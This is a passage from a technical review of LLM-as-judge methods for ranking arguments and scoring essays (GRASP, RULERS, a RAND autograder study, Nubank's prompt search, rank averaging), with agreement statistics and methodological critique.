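For example, one argument in a pool of forty about giving young people's votes more weight claims that secure blockchain platforms could handle votes of unequal weight. All six judges' GRASP rankings put this argument in the top three, while their holistic rankings put it between 17th and 39th. It addresses how such votes could be counted, but not why they should have unequal weight. The other arguments attacked it only weakly, perhaps because it is beside the point. The GRASP rankings are consistent here, but most readers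 looking for the strongest arguments would probably agree with the lower holistic ranks.

Such cases may be common, because a GRASP ranking is almost the same as sorting the arguments by the total strength of the attacks on them. The absolute correlation between the two orders was about 0.96.

Misra and colleagues accept that GRASP doesn't measure truth, persuasiveness or style, and suggest using it alongside other rankings. For example, a website could rank arguments by how convincing they are and flag those that do much worse on GRASP. The researchers also answer part of the objection with their structural-sufficiency prompt, which asked for a holistic ranking by the same quality GRASP measures. Agreement was far lower under that prompt than with GRASP, so changing the question was not enough to produce the gain in agreement.

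This is a good reply, although some of the holistic answers in that comparison were probably malformed. It still doesn't show that breaking up the task would make rankings by overall strength equally steady. To test that, the same six judges could compare the same arguments in pairs for overall strength, with the Bradley-Terry model combining the verdicts. If τ were again near 0.62, most of the gain would come from breaking up the task, and users could get steadier rankings without changing the question.

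### Fixed rubrics and separate criteria

Another approach keeps the original criteria but gives the judge less freedom in applying them. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to convert a rubric into a checklist before any judging, then applied the same checklist to every text. The judge scored each item 0, 1 or 2 and supported its scores with exact quotations, which a program looked up in the text.

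A criterion's score on a scale from 1 to S is 1 + (S − 1)μ, rounded to the nearest whole number, where μ is the item total divided by the maximum possible total. For example, if five items receive 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10, so the criterion scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 on a six-point scale. If too few quotations are genuine, the program keeps the score below the high range. Finally, calibration uses texts that people have already scored to bring the judge's scores closer to human ones.

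The table shows agreement with human scores on argumentative essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large score differences more than small ones.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.432 |
| Each criterion scored separately | 0.557 |
| One step extracts evidence, another scores it | 0.465 |
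| RULERS | 0.728 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.699 |
| RULERS without checking quotations | 0.690 |
| RULERS without calibration | 0.264 |

Fixing the checklist contributed only 0.03, and almost all of the advantage depended on calibration. This makes the result less useful for ranking, because part of the calibration stretches the scores to match the human distribution, which leaves their order unchanged. Another part learns how to weight the criteria, which can improve a ranking, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

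The consistency results are more encouraging. With RULERS, four judges scored between 0.683 and 0.728 on the essays, compared with 0.155 to 0.499 with the plain rubric. Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the criteria and paraphrased the rubric. Reversal greatly reduced the plain method's agreement with people, while RULERS hardly changed. But agreement with people can stay the same while individual verdicts change, so the essays' ranking may still have changed.

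Quoting evidence suits some criteria better than others, because a judge can quote a claim or an example but not a missing premise. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed checklist preserves any mistakes in the original rubric.

A study from the research institute RAND found less benefit in this kind of structure. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric on 235 argumentative school essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of responses to harmful requests:

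- Single rubric: one request contains the task, the scale and the text.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the judge checks each required element separately and answers yes or no.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: software searches for instructions that reduce the scoring error.

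The single rubric did best overall, and criteria decomposition consistently did worse. The list of items sometimes helped with smaller models or with tasks that had many required elements. However, the report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is weak evidence for the single rubric. It compares the method with baseline graders that also used a single rubric but ran on other models, so it mostly reflects the choice of model.

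Dev and colleagues measured how far the judge's scores were from expert scores. Uniformly harsh scoring would increase that distance without changing the ranking, so their results don't show that decomposition makes rankings less stable. They are still a good reason to test a simple rubric first. Huynh and colleagues measured τ and often found better agreement with people when the judge handled each criterion in a separate request.

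The two studies of rubrics also adjusted their methods using different data. Hong and colleagues calibrated RULERS with human scores. Dev and colleagues chose the weights for their subcriteria using 85 examples generated by a language model. Those weights may reflect a model's version of weak and strong essays, which could explain some of the poor results.

### Searching for a better prompt

The choice of examples also matters when software rewrites the prompt. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the financial company Nubank develops prompts for judges that assess customer-support conversations. People label conversations first, and the company relies on a judge only if the human labels agree well enough. Nubank then improves the judge's prompt with GEPA, a search method in which a strong model analyzes the judge's errors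 and proposes revisions. The software keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs between the goals.

Gupta and colleagues compare Cohen's κ between two judges before and after the search to see whether the new prompt also makes judges agree more. They report that well-specified rubrics gave stable scores across models of different sizes and from different companies.

A rise in κ can exaggerate the change in verdicts. If one judge passes all 100 conversations and another passes 95, they agree on 95% of cases, yet κ is 0 because they would be expected to agree that often by chance. Reports of an improvement in κ should therefore also give the percentage of cases on which the judges agree.

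This success is compatible with the view of Misra and colleagues that prompt engineering alone can't make holistic ranking reliable. They tested two handwritten rewrites and had no human labels. A search can try many more prompts and discard those that do worse on labelled examples. The task at Nubank is also easier to specify. A rubric can state what a support agent must do, such as confirming that an action succeeded before telling the customer it did, and the judge assesses one conversation at a time. A holistic judge has no comparable rule for weighing lost competition against lonely users, yet it has to make that sort of choice for every pair in the list.

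A prompt search could still help with arguments if the user had enough good human verdicts. Quality matters because the search favours prompts that reproduce the verdicts, including any errors in them. In the RAND study, prompt optimisation did poorly partly because it overfitted to peculiarities of the artificial examples that didn't carry over to real ones.

A small set of labels causes a similar problem. Suppose 50 candidate prompts each agree with people on 70% of pairs in the long run. On a test of 100 pairs, the best of them would score about 80% by luck if their errors were independent. The effect is smaller when candidates resemble each other, but the winner's score will usually still be too high. The user should therefore test the chosen prompt on new motions. This would also help reveal directional drift that a familiar benchmark can miss.

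### Averaging over prompts, orders and judges

The user can also average several complete rankings by sorting the arguments by their average rank, a method known as the Borda count. This requires no labels and no new kind of question. In Kemeny aggregation, the user instead chooses the order that reverses the fewest pairs of arguments across all the rankings. Misra and colleagues used both methods to find the consensus of their judges, with nearly identical results.

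The benefit can be estimated from the agreement between single judges. If any two judges' rankings have a correlation of ρ, the average rankings of two separate panels of k judges should have a correlation of about

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the multi-turn debates, ρ was 0.380 for holistic ranking. For panels of six judges, the formula gives 0.79, close to the 0.779 between two single judges using GRASP. So six holistic requests, one to each judge, might produce about as steady a ranking as 380 GRASP requests to one judge, and the judges would still be asked which arguments are strongest.

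This is only an estimate, because Misra and colleagues didn't compare panels. It assumes that the judges in the second panel are as similar to those in the first as the six are to each other. But the estimate suggests that averaging is worth trying before a more expensive method.

The rankings being combined should come from requests that differ in whatever the user wants to average out. Repeating an identical request reduces rerun noise but not position bias. Also ranking the list in reverse order mostly cancels a simple bias toward early arguments. Using different wordings reduces the effect of one unusual phrase, and using different judges reduces the effect of one model's biases. Combining three wordings, four list orders and three judges takes 36 requests per debate, less than a tenth of the number GRASP requires for twenty arguments.

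Rankings should be averaged only across prompt wordings that use the same criterion. Averaging a ranking by logic with a ranking by rhetoric gives each quality half the weight, which the user may not want. Keeping the two rankings separate lets readers see when an argument is well reasoned but unpersuasive, or the reverse.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the rankings share, such as a preference for detailed arguments. Ocampo and colleagues took the majority verdict over three runs for every pair, but Mistral-22B's preference for "B" remained. They suggest that combining different models might do better than their best single judge, but they didn't test this.

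An average can also hide disagreement. The search-warrant argument's five holistic ranks average 13.6, although no judge ranked it near 14th. A website that showed only the top ten would leave it out, and readers would not learn that two of the five judges had put it in their top seven. The site could show the range of ranks beside the average, or reserve a few places for arguments the judges disagree about.
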